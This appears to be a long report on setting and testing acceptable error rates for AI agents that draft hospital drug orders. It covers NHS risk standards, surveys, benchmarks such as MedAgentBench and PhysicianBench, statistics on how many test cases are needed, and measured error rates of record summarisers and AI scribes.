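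The NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it, so a hospital can't rely on the vendor's risk assessment alone. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. Under DCB0129, manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer has to argue in a written safety case that the remaining risk is justified. According to Safehand, the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) appears in the guidance to the standards, not in their requirements.

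Both standards are under review. NHS England acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI, and its 2025 focus groups identified the same gap. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Health bodies currently need only "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has since created powers to make such standards binding on both health bodies and software suppliers, and new versions will probably be made binding under those powers.

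A safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* contains a risk matrix that turns likelihood and consequence into a score from 1 to 5:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

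A score of 1 needs no further action. A score of 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit, and a score of 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. One patient's death counts as major and several deaths as catastrophic.

The matrix defines likelihood in words, so the same risk can be rated tolerable or unacceptable depending on whether likelihood is judged per order or per year. If an agent causes one fatal overdose in every 100,000 orders, the likelihood for a single order is very low, so the score is 2 and the risk is tolerable. But a hospital with 100,000 such orders a year should expect about one death a year, so the likelihood is high and the score is 4, which is unacceptable. A hospital using this matrix should replace the words with numbers and state whether they apply to an order or to a year.

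### What clinicians and patients accept

After an AI program for reading knee X-rays misclassified its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital, the team there began to wonder how many mistakes it should allow. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report what error rates 44 radiology staff, including secretaries and administrators, would accept. On average, they accepted errors in 11.3% of readings by people and 6.8% of readings by AI. These averages exclude a 45th person, who would have accepted 80% from AI. In an earlier study, human readers had made errors in 10% to 14% of such readings and the program in 13%. The staff's limit for people was therefore close to the actual human error rate, while their limit for AI was about half the program's.

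*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) put similar questions to physicians and the public in Sweden. Respondents expected AI to do better than physicians, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. Developments Today's *High expectations, limited trust* reports that the survey went to 1,000 people and that 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. Many of the public wanted AI to miss no cases among patients with chest pain, while physicians would allow a small margin of error. That standard of no missed cases is hard to meet in practice because the surest way to achieve it is to treat everyone with chest pain as an emergency.

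In two surveys, clinicians set a higher standard for AI that supports diagnosis than for AI used in screening. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists. For help with a diagnosis, 52% wanted AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, compared with 38% for melanoma screening by non-specialists. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, an older survey of several specialties, 80% wanted AI to be better than the average specialist at supporting diagnosis, and 64% wanted this for screening.

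People seem less concerned about who makes the errors when they have to choose between complete services. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) had 181 people, most of them with eye disease, rank ways of reading retinal scans. The error rate and the presence of a second reader each accounted for about 34% of their preferences. Whether the first reader was a person or an AI accounted for only 11%. They valued an AI second reader almost as much as a human one. Only about half of those who started the survey finished it, and all had volunteered, so the respondents may have been unusually comfortable with AI.

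Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose one visit from each pair of imaginary visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. People were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner added 19 points, and one better than a specialist added 32. FDA approval added 11 points.

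None of these surveys covered drug orders, and their percentages don't transfer well. At a 6.8% error rate, an agent would write 6,800 wrong orders in 100,000. That rate might be tolerable for duplicate blood tests but would be disastrous for insulin. The more useful finding for a hospital is that patients want to know the error rate and whether somebody checks the result.

### Should the limit be stricter for AI?

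People may hold AI to a higher standard simply because they forgive other people more easily. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women said that to err is human, and most expected healthcare technology to make no mistakes. This attitude is understandable, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor makes more errors than the AI would, and there are better arguments for a stricter limit.

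Scale alone doesn't justify requiring a lower error rate per order from agents than from doctors. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent used in 1,000 hospitals like the one above would let 10,000 severe errors through every year, and a regulator should care about that total. But doctors writing the same number of orders with the same error rate would injure just as many people.

Correlated errors are a stronger reason. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that an AI's mistakes could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day. Suppose that 2% of the agent's drafts, or about 38 a week, are for potassium, and that a software update makes it double every potassium dose. If staff take a week to notice, the agent will have written 38 wrong orders, and a pharmacist who missed the first might well miss the rest for the same reason. Doctors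 who share an order entry system share its faults too, but they don't all start misreading potassium results at the same time. The vendor can also correct the agent everywhere at once, which is much quicker than retraining hundreds of doctors, but on balance correlated errors justify a lower limit for severe errors and a limit on how many patients one fault can affect before somebody notices.

Accountability is a less convincing reason to set a lower acceptable error rate. An injured patient needs to know who is responsible, and halving the agent's error rate doesn't make that clearer. The hospital and the vendor have to settle who is responsible before the agent goes into use. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a legal article, argues that accuracy alone cannot create a duty to use AI. It recommends that bodies such as NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS,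 help decide when a tool has become part of responsible practice, so that the decision doesn't fall on individual clinicians.

The main argument against a stricter limit is that patients are also harmed while they wait for care. In *First, do NOHARM*, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, but doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. By that comparison, even the worst model was better than doing nothing. Lenskjold and colleagues also ask whether a department short of radiologists should accept slightly less accurate AI if it reduces the workload.

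How much this argument matters depends on what would happen without the agent. On a staffed ward, the doctor would write the potassium order herself, perhaps an hour later, so the agent should be compared with that delay. Comparing it with no treatment is much more realistic for a patient who runs out of a heart drug and can't get an appointment for three weeks. A hospital can include the benefit of faster treatment in its calculation by subtracting the injuries it prevents. If the agent in the example prevented five injuries this way, its net harm would be eight injuries. The hospital would have to measure that benefit as carefully as the errors, since vendors have a strong incentive to overstate it.

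### Different limits for different orders

A hospital can also use the formula in reverse, starting with the number of injuries it will accept and calculating the highest error rate the agent may have for each type of order. The table below uses a limit of one serious injury per 100,000 orders of each type. The shares and chances are again invented, and a hospital would need its own pharmacists to estimate the real values.

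| Order | Example of an error | Share passing the checks | Chance of serious injury | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine laboratory test | An unnecessary potassium test | 100% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Renewal | A drug the patient should have stopped | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Insulin | A tenfold overdose | 10% | 50% | 0.02% |
| Chemotherapy | A weekly dose ordered every day | 2% | 50% | 0.1% |

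The highest limit is 500 times the lowest. The hospital would probably set the limit for laboratory tests well below 10%, because extra tests cost money and cause discomfort. A missing test can be far more dangerous than an extra one, as it was for the patient on furosemide in the first section, so the hospital needs a separate, much lower limit for omissions.

An agent renewing an order only has to continue an earlier decision, and doctors make fewer errors when they copy orders. Renewals can still be dangerous if the patient's condition has changed since then or the patient has missed a clotting test, like the warfarin patients in the general practice study. A hospital might therefore accept the 0.2% limit for most drugs but require a recent clotting test result before the agent can renew warfarin.

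Insulin has the strictest limit in the table. The right dose depends on recent blood sugar readings and whether the patient is eating, and an overdose can cause brain damage or death within hours.

Chemotherapy has a looser limit than insulin in this example because specialist pharmacists check every chemotherapy order and miss only 2% of the errors. If they came to trust the agent and missed 20%, the highest acceptable error rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. Serious injuries from chemotherapy are often fatal, so a hospital might allow them in only one in a million orders. That would lower the limit to 0.01% even if the pharmacists still missed only 2% of errors.

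The acceptable error rate also depends on who uses the agent. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated nurses who received advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The predicted error rate was 14% for nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks and 26% for new nurses on complex ones. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the range was 5% to 9%. These results are simulated, but they suggest that an agent acceptable in a specialist unit by day could be too unreliable for a newly qualified doctor covering several wards at night.

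## Testing an agent in a simulated record system

The hospital in the last section's example could accept severe errors in 0.5% of an agent's drafts, provided its other checks missed no more than 2% of those errors. It needs to know whether the agent meets that limit before using the agent in patient care. Researchers test agents in a simulated record system, a working copy of the software filled with records of de-identified or invented patients. They give the agent a task, let it read the record and write orders, and compare those orders with what physicians consider correct.

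### How MedAgentBench works

*MedAgentBench*, the source of the potassium rule in the first section, has 300 such tasks. Two internal medicine physicians wrote them, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. The simulated record covers 100 patients and holds 785,000 entries, including laboratory results, diagnoses and drug orders, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025).

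The tasks come in ten types, with 30 versions of each. Some only require the agent to find information, such as a patient's average blood sugar. Five types can end in a change to the record. In one of these, the agent applies the potassium rule to the patient's latest result and pairs any replacement order with a blood test at 8 the next morning. It should order the usual 40 mEq and the blood test for a patient at 3.1, but nothing for a patient at 4.1.

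A fixed program grades the attempt by checking the agent's answer and the text of its proposed orders. The agent gets one attempt at each task and passes only if everything is right, so an order for 40 mEq without the morning test fails.

In the first results, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best of the 12 models, passing 69.67% of the tasks, and Mistral v0.3, a small open model, did worst, passing 4%. Those models are long out of date. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues (2026), in *MedAgentBench v2*, reached 91.0% with GPT-4.1 after rewriting the scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools around the model. With the old scaffold, the agent had to write each web request itself and often made syntax errors. The new one has ready-made functions for searching the record and creating orders, a calculator, and instructions to plan first and check every condition before acting. GPT-4.1 is also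 newer than the models in the first round, so the new scaffold may not account for the whole gain.

The score rose to 98.0% when the agent could learn from its failures. For some of the failed tasks, a language model compared the agent's answer with the expected one and added a short piece of advice to the agent's instructions. One task was to order a new HbA1c test (a measure of long-term blood sugar) if the last result was more than a year old. The task didn't say what to do for patients with no earlier result, and the added advice was to order the test for them too. This taught the agent a convention of the benchmark but little about medicine. A hospital could teach an agent its own conventions in the same way, but it would have to test the agent on tasks not used in the teaching. The *MedAgentBench v2* agent passed 266 of 300 new tasks (88.67%).

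When a hospital approves an agent, it should therefore name the scaffold as well as the model, because a vendor can change the error rate by altering either.

### Longer tasks and newer models

The tasks in *MedAgentBench* are short, and their instructions spell out the rule to follow. *PhysicianBench* has 100 longer tasks, which Stanford researchers adapted from real cases where a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. The agent might have to work out a patient's stroke risk from the record, choose a treatment, write the orders and document the plan. An average task takes 27 tool calls. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total. A program checks some of these by looking in the record for the right order, while a language model grades reasoning and notes. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

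GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models tested in the paper, which came out in May 2026. It completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single run, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.7% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open model. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

An agent can score 46% while getting most of its orders right. The tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, and an agent with an 89% chance of passing each one would pass all of them in only about 46% of tasks. GPT-5.5 seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, it left out something the graders required, such as a dose or a monitoring plan.

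About a fifth of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints were failures to carry out an action. In most of these, the agent described the right action in its note but never created the order.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent, MIRA, with doctors. MIRA worked through 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of real American hospital records. The cases covered eight conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, prescribed drugs and arranged operations, choosing from more than 85,000 options. On 311 of the cases, it made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians who worked through the same simulation were right 78.1% of the time, and a second group, mostly junior doctors, 71.1%.

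Topol points out in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that MIRA worked only with text, on clean and complete cases, in conversations of at most 20 turns. These restrictions may hinder doctors, who are used to seeing and examining their patients, more than a language model. The results are still good evidence that an agent can work through a whole emergency visit, and *PhysicianBench* alone would give too pessimistic a view.

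### What a single score leaves out

Ferber and colleagues also had a board-certified physician check 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, for 56 patients, field by field. The dose was right in 97.6% of them, the frequency in 99.1% and the route (by mouth or into a vein, for example) in 97%. A prescription is wrong if any field is wrong, so the error rate per prescription can be higher than the rate for any single field. The physician found 42 errors across all seven fields, so between 15 (3.2%) and 42 (9.0%) of the prescriptions were wrong, depending on how many errors were in the same prescription. The hospital's limit applies to whole orders, so the hospital should ask vendors for the error rate per order. Some of the 468 prescriptions were for drugs that patients already took at home, which are easier to get right, so the error rate for new orders could be higher.

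A pass mark also counts every failure equally. In *MedAgentBench v2*, the agent sometimes booked the morning blood test for a patient whose potassium was normal, which would mean an unnecessary needle prick. It also ordered potassium for patients who didn't need it, which could injure someone with failing kidneys. It failed a heart-rate task because it reported missing data as "-1" once when the grading program required it twice. Someone has to read the failures to grade their severity.

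Omissions can hide behind a good score as well. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, built a test from 2,428 real visits to general practitioners. The agent can question a simulated patient, examine, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. They tested 16 models on 485 of the cases. In 201 of these the patient needed a referral, and in 284 the general practitioner could treat the patient. These are the results for five of the models:

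| Model | Correct diagnosis | Needed referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at diagnosis but missed two-thirds of the needed referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer because it referred most patients, whether or not they needed it. Opus 4.7 chose correctly between treating and referring in 55.9% of cases. Never referring anyone would have been correct in 58.6% of cases, the share of patients who didn't need a referral. Of the 16 models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than this, at 60.2%, and it missed more than three-quarters of the needed referrals.

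The right answers in *GPAgentBench-2K* depend on the referral habits of one primary-care network, so an agent given that network's written referral rules might do much better. Missed referrals should still count toward the hospital's separate limit for omissions.

The same test is a reason to distrust scores from medical question-and-answer tests. The researchers ran it several times, starting with only two actions and adding the others one by one. The models had access to the same facts each time, either at the start or by asking for them. Their diagnoses became less accurate with every added action, by up to 21 percentage points in total. A vendor may truthfully advertise how well its model diagnoses from a written summary, but the model may do worse as an agent that has to decide what to look up.

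### Different orders for the same patient

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can write different orders for the same patient. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in 1,000 runs of tasks from *MedAgentBench*. Two models each attempted 50 tasks, drawn from the five types that can involve an order. Each model ran every task five times with identical inputs at a low randomness setting and five times at a higher one.

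The larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, varied most. At the higher setting, it wrote an order at least once in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed across the five runs. In 26 tasks, an order that appeared in some runs was missing from others. In 28, the runs differed in clinical content, such as the test, the drug or a recorded value, and in three of those the dose changed. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent failed all five runs, so its score stayed the same even though its orders differed. When an order was missing, the agent had usually declared the task finished.

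These rates come from two small open models, compressed to save memory, that a hospital could run on its own computers, so the rates don't describe frontier agents. Both models used the old scaffold and passed only 18% to 31% of runs. The smaller one, Qwen3 4B, never varied in clinical content. Neither model changed what it ordered in any task it passed all five times, so the study shows that agents can fail inconsistently but leaves open whether better agents also vary when they succeed.

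GPT-5.5, a stronger model, completed 57.4% of the *PhysicianBench* tasks at least once in three runs but only 28% on all three, so success depended on the run for about three tasks in ten. The researchers compared only the outcomes, so GPT-5.5's orders may have varied more or less than these results suggest.

The chance that an agent succeeds on all of k runs is often written pass^k. If p is the chance of success on one run and the runs are independent, it is p multiplied by itself k times:

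**pass^k = p^k**

If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of completing every task, it would complete about 10% of them in all three runs (0.463 × 0.463 × 0.463). The actual figure, 28%, is much higher because it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. For a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of p^k, where p is the agent's chance of completing a given task on one run. Two agents with the same single-run score can therefore have very different pass^k scores. Suppose one agent always completes the same half of its tasks and never the other half, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both score 50% on a single run, but over three runs the first scores 50% and the second 12.5%. The first is much easier to use safely, because a hospital can restrict it to the tasks it can do.

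The formula also shows that an agent that is nearly always right will probably still make a mistake over a year. The agent in the earlier example drafts about 2,000 potassium orders a year. If it has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%.

A hospital can run its most dangerous cases, such as insulin and potassium, perhaps 20 times each and compare the resulting orders. It should do this under realistic conditions, with the server handling other requests, as a busy hospital's server always will be. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that even with randomness switched off, some answers changed when the server was handling other requests. Those changes were in the wording of answers to test questions, not in orders.

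### Orders that never reach the record

When an agent sends an order in *MedAgentBench*, the test software checks that the text is in a valid data format and sends the agent a success message, but leaves the record unchanged. The designers chose this because the record server takes about 90 seconds to start and would have needed a reset after every order that changed the record.

To check what a real server would have done, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses on the record server that comes with the test. The server created the order at the address for service requests, but returned an error and created nothing at the general address. *MedAgentBench* reports success to the agent in both cases. In 12 of the 43 tasks above, the Llama agent sent its orders to different addresses on different runs. The false success messages did not inflate its score, since none of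 the runs that passed had used an address the server would refuse. But when the agent did use such an address, it did not receive the error message that might have prompted it to try again.

An unchanged record also makes some dangerous mistakes impossible to test. Suppose an agent orders 40 mEq of potassium, then rereads the record before finishing. A real system should show the new order, but *MedAgentBench* doesn't, so the test can't show whether the agent would notice it or order another 40 mEq. The same applies to an agent that has to cancel one drug before starting another.

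In *PhysicianBench*, the server does carry out the orders, and the grading program then checks the record for them. Each task gets a fresh copy of the server, so one task can't affect the next. This is a better test, but it uses a general open-source server without a particular hospital's permissions, order menus or alerts. Before release, a hospital should repeat the test in its own non-live copy of the record system. It should also make some tools fail on purpose (discussed later with the checks on tool calls).

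### Long task lists and wrong patients

Most of these tests give the agent one task at a time. On a real ward, it may have to handle the morning results of 30 patients at once. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on batches of 5 to 80 tasks that involved finding information, extracting it and calculating doses. A single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% in batches of 5 to 16.6% in batches of 80.

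In another design, one program hands each task to a separate agent. Accuracy was 90.6% for batches of 5 and 65.3% for batches of 80, and this design used up to 65 times less text. It is clearly the better choice, but 65.3% accuracy is still far too low for ordering drugs. A vendor that tested its agent only on single tasks has not shown that it can handle a ward round. The hospital should test the agent with the longest task list it will allow and enforce that limit in the software.

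A long list also gives an agent more chances to mix up patients. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, another 2026 paper by Klang and others, *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity*, found that agents act without noticing errors in a patient's identity. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* concludes from this that checking the final answer is not enough, since a mistake about the patient at the start can affect every later step. For example, an agent might read a potassium of 3.1 in one patient's chart, correctly calculate a dose of 40 mEq, and order it for another patient. A reviewer who checked only the potassium result and the dose would find nothing wrong.

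A hospital can test whether an agent catches patient mix-ups by planting known errors, a method called fault injection. It could give the agent a name that doesn't match the patient number, two patients with the same surname, or a request about one patient while another's chart is open. In each case, the agent should stop and ask. An agent that picks a patient without asking has failed, even if the choice is correct. The hospital should count how often the agent stops for a planted error and how often it stops when nothing is wrong, because staff will soon ignore an agent that asks too often.

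### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes no severe errors in a test. Its true error rate may still be above zero, since the test may just have missed the cases where it fails. A simple calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

1. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases are all clean is (1 − p)^n.
2. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
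3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.
4. The upper limit is therefore about **3/n**.

With 600 clean cases, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%, which is just enough for the hospital in the example. To let the agent issue orders with no later checks, the hospital would have to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean cases.

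The physician who checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients found no severe drug interactions and no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. By the rule, either problem could still affect up to about 5% of patients. In a separate test, the agent admitted all 38 patients who needed to be in hospital, but it could still miss up to about 8% of such patients.

If the test does turn up a severe error, the agent hasn't necessarily failed, but the hospital needs more cases to show that the rate is below its limit:

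| Severe errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 77,500 |

The hospital has to choose the number of cases before testing starts. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, or lets the vendor try again after every failure, a bad agent will eventually pass by luck.

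A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent with a true severe error rate of 0.25%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 600 cases without a severe error. At a rate of 0.05%, a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A hospital that expects its agent to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a much larger test that allows a few errors.

Running 30,000 cases would cost less than $1,000 at the rate in *MedAgentBench v2*, where a task cost about three cents and took 8 to 21 seconds. Judging the results takes much more time. If a pharmacist needs five minutes for each case, 30,000 cases take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. A program can grade simple tasks such as the potassium order, and a language model can grade some of the rest, though it also makes errors. This makes an error limit of 1 in 10,000 very hard to prove for an agent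 alone, which is a strong reason to keep other checks behind it.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and simulated cases often aren't. *MedAgentBench* has 300 tasks, made up of 30 versions of each of ten types. An agent that understands the potassium rule will probably get most of the 30 potassium tasks right, and one that misunderstands it could get them all wrong, so those tasks are much weaker evidence than 30 unrelated cases would be. Running one case 600 times shows only how reliably the agent handles that case.

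The test cases should also resemble the hospital's own orders. If 2% of the agent's drafts are for potassium, a random sample of 600 contains about 12 of them. Twelve error-free potassium orders are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%, so a hospital with a separate limit for potassium needs a separate sample. Wrong-patient orders also need a larger sample. Clinicians in the large American health system described earlier noticed and corrected a wrong-patient order about once in every 1,900 orders. To show that an agent makes this mistake no more often than that, the hospital would need about 5,700 orders with no wrong-patient errors.

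Small tests have the same weakness when they find no difference between groups of patients. When Ferber and colleagues changed the simulated patient's sex in 80 cases, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that the fall was no longer statistically significant and called the agent's performance stable. A hospital should be more cautious, because 80 cases are too few to rule out a drop that would matter to half of its patients.

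All of these numbers apply to one version of the agent, so the hospital needs to test again if the vendor changes the model or the scaffold. Rerunning the 600 cases costs very little, but a pharmacist has to judge any new orders that the grading program can't. The results are also valid only if the vendor hasn't used the cases to improve the agent, so the hospital should keep some of them secret and replace them from time to time.

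## Failure rates of language-model tools in clinical use

A simulated record can't reproduce everything that happens on a real ward, so a hospital would also like to know how often agents write wrong orders for real patients. The nearest studies mostly examine tools that produce text: summaries of a patient's record, notes of a visit, or advice about treatment. Their errors still matter for orders, because an order-entry agent has to read the same records and recordings before it can order anything. If it misreads a potassium of 3.1 as 4.1, it will order nothing, and so will a doctor who relies on a summary with the same mistake. (Tools that review a clinician's own decisions, such as the NHS system mentioned earlier and one at Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, come later, as does the Utah pilot of prescription renewals.)

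### Summaries of a patient's record

Researchers at Stanford tested an agent that drafts the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay for the next doctor. *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes*, published in JAMA Network Open, describes the ten-week pilot on one general medical unit in 2025. Each night the agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the patients' notes and emailed a draft to the physician. It wrote 1,274 drafts, and physicians used its text in 219 of 384 discharges.

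The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts, judging each one as the agent had written it. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations, meaning invented facts, in 2. They also graded the harm each draft could do if nobody edited it. *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract on the same pilot, gives the full breakdown:

| Potential harm from the unedited draft | Drafts |
|---|---|
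| None | 88 |
| Mild, unlikely to happen | 9 |
| Mild, likely | 1 |
| Mild, extremely likely | 1 |
| Moderate, likely | 1 |
| Severe | 0 |

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that two independent investigators later reviewed the draft rated moderately harmful and decided that its instruction posed no risk. The omissions were mostly plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that the draft mentioned but played down. These faults are fairly mild in a summary that a physician will read and correct. They would be worse in an ordering agent, which could leave out a patient's regular heart drug if it skipped the plan for a stable condition.

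These results are encouraging, but 100 drafts are too few to rule out severe errors. By the 3/n rule, finding no severe errors in 100 drafts is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, six times the 0.5% limit in the hospital example. The drafts also weren't a random sample. Physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, and a physician who finds a draft full of mistakes may well delete it without filling in a form. The unit's patients were also less seriously ill than many hospital patients.

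Stanford has measured errors in a second tool, ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart from inside the record system and can pass a question to any of several language models. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) examined a 10% sample of conversations from the first three months of general use. The sample contained 719 summaries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each one with passages from the patient's record. It flagged a statement as a hallucination if the record didn't support it and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it. Summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, or 2.33 unsupported statements, and half had no more than one. In an earlier pilot, 447 summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported statements.

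Because the judge checked only what the summaries contained, it couldn't count omissions. The average also gives a wrong job title the same weight as a wrong dose. People who reviewed the pilot summaries found that most errors involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory results, who had done what, and the general purpose of a treatment plan. Errors in dates and numbers are especially worrying for orders, because the potassium rule depends on the latest result and its exact value. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, surgeons gave 150 ratings for correctness. Of these, 35 were in the two lowest grades, and 26 of those 35 were for summaries in which the surgeons thought the agent had miscounted the days since the operation.

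One of ChatEHR's automatic tasks comes closer to proposing an order. It searches for inpatients who might be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians agreed with its suggestions in 81% of their feedback. That figure doesn't measure how many suitable patients the search missed.

A language model's count of another model's errors can also be far too high. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues studied a similar tool at Duke University. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge, with prompts borrowed from earlier work on such tools. It flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies in 70 outputs, and found neither in 47 of them. The researchers then checked all 187 claims in five outputs by hand. The judge had passed 170 claims, all correctly, but the chart supported 11 of the 17 it had flagged. Another two were true but lacked a citation, which leaves four real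 errors. If ChatEHR's judge wrongly flagged claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 0.5 errors per summary instead of 2.33. Five outputs from another hospital are a weak basis for that correction, but a hospital that uses a model as a judge should have people check a sample of the model's flags.

Error rates can also differ a lot between kinds of document written by the same agent. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* describes an agent that writes emergency discharge summaries and pre-anaesthetic assessments. Two raters each judged 100 of the pre-anaesthetic drafts, and they expected the draft to improve decisions in 34.5% of the 200 ratings, make no difference in 49% and make decisions worse in 16.5%. The discharge summaries scored better for safety on average (4.73 against 3.88). A good result for one kind of document is therefore weak evidence about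 another kind, and even weaker evidence about orders.

### Notes and orders from recorded visits

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and write the visit note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the Canadian province chose the 20 scribes it approved for healthcare providers to buy. Each vendor ran the same two simulated recordings through its software, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings.

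| Error | Vendors (of 20) |
|---|---|
| The note named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| The note contained invented information | 9 |
| At least one note missed key details about the patient's mental health | 17 |
| Both notes missed such details | 6 |

The fabricated details included blood tests and a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned in the recordings. In a product that also queues orders, the same mistake could send the doctor an unwanted blood test order to approve.

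These figures count vendors, so they don't give the error rate per note. The audit covered 40 notes, two from each vendor. Seventeen vendors left out mental-health details in at least one note, and six of them did so in both, so the omission affected 23 notes (58%). Twelve vendors recorded the wrong drug, but the audit doesn't separate those that did so once from those that did so twice, so the error could have appeared in 12 to 24 notes (30% to 60%).

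The test may make the scribes look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes in their own offices and only had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited them, so they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. On the other hand, Will Falk, a consultant, objects that better generations of scribes have appeared since the test (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The purchasing scheme began in April 2025, so vendors have had at least a year and a half to improve their products.

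According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Ontario's minister for procurement, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not during appointments. This is true but not very reassuring, because the province still approved all 20 vendors. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, and a vendor could score zero on it and still pass.

Scribes have made dangerous mistakes with real patients as well. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described one at a US National Academies workshop in April 2026. She and her patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." An agent that drafted orders from that note could have renewed the drug. Lee warned at the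 same workshop, in *AI in Clinical Practice*, that such an error can spread because the next AI summary may treat it as established history.

The products from Oracle, Epic and Abridge draft orders from a recorded visit, but none of these studies counted errors in such orders. Shah and colleagues mention Epic's feature but give no error rate for it. The closest figure is probably MIRA's 3.2% to 9.0% of prescriptions, but MIRA did not work from speech. A hospital considering one of these products should ask the vendor how many of every 100 drafted orders are wrong, and how many orders the doctor mentioned aloud never reached the queue.

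### Advice about treatment

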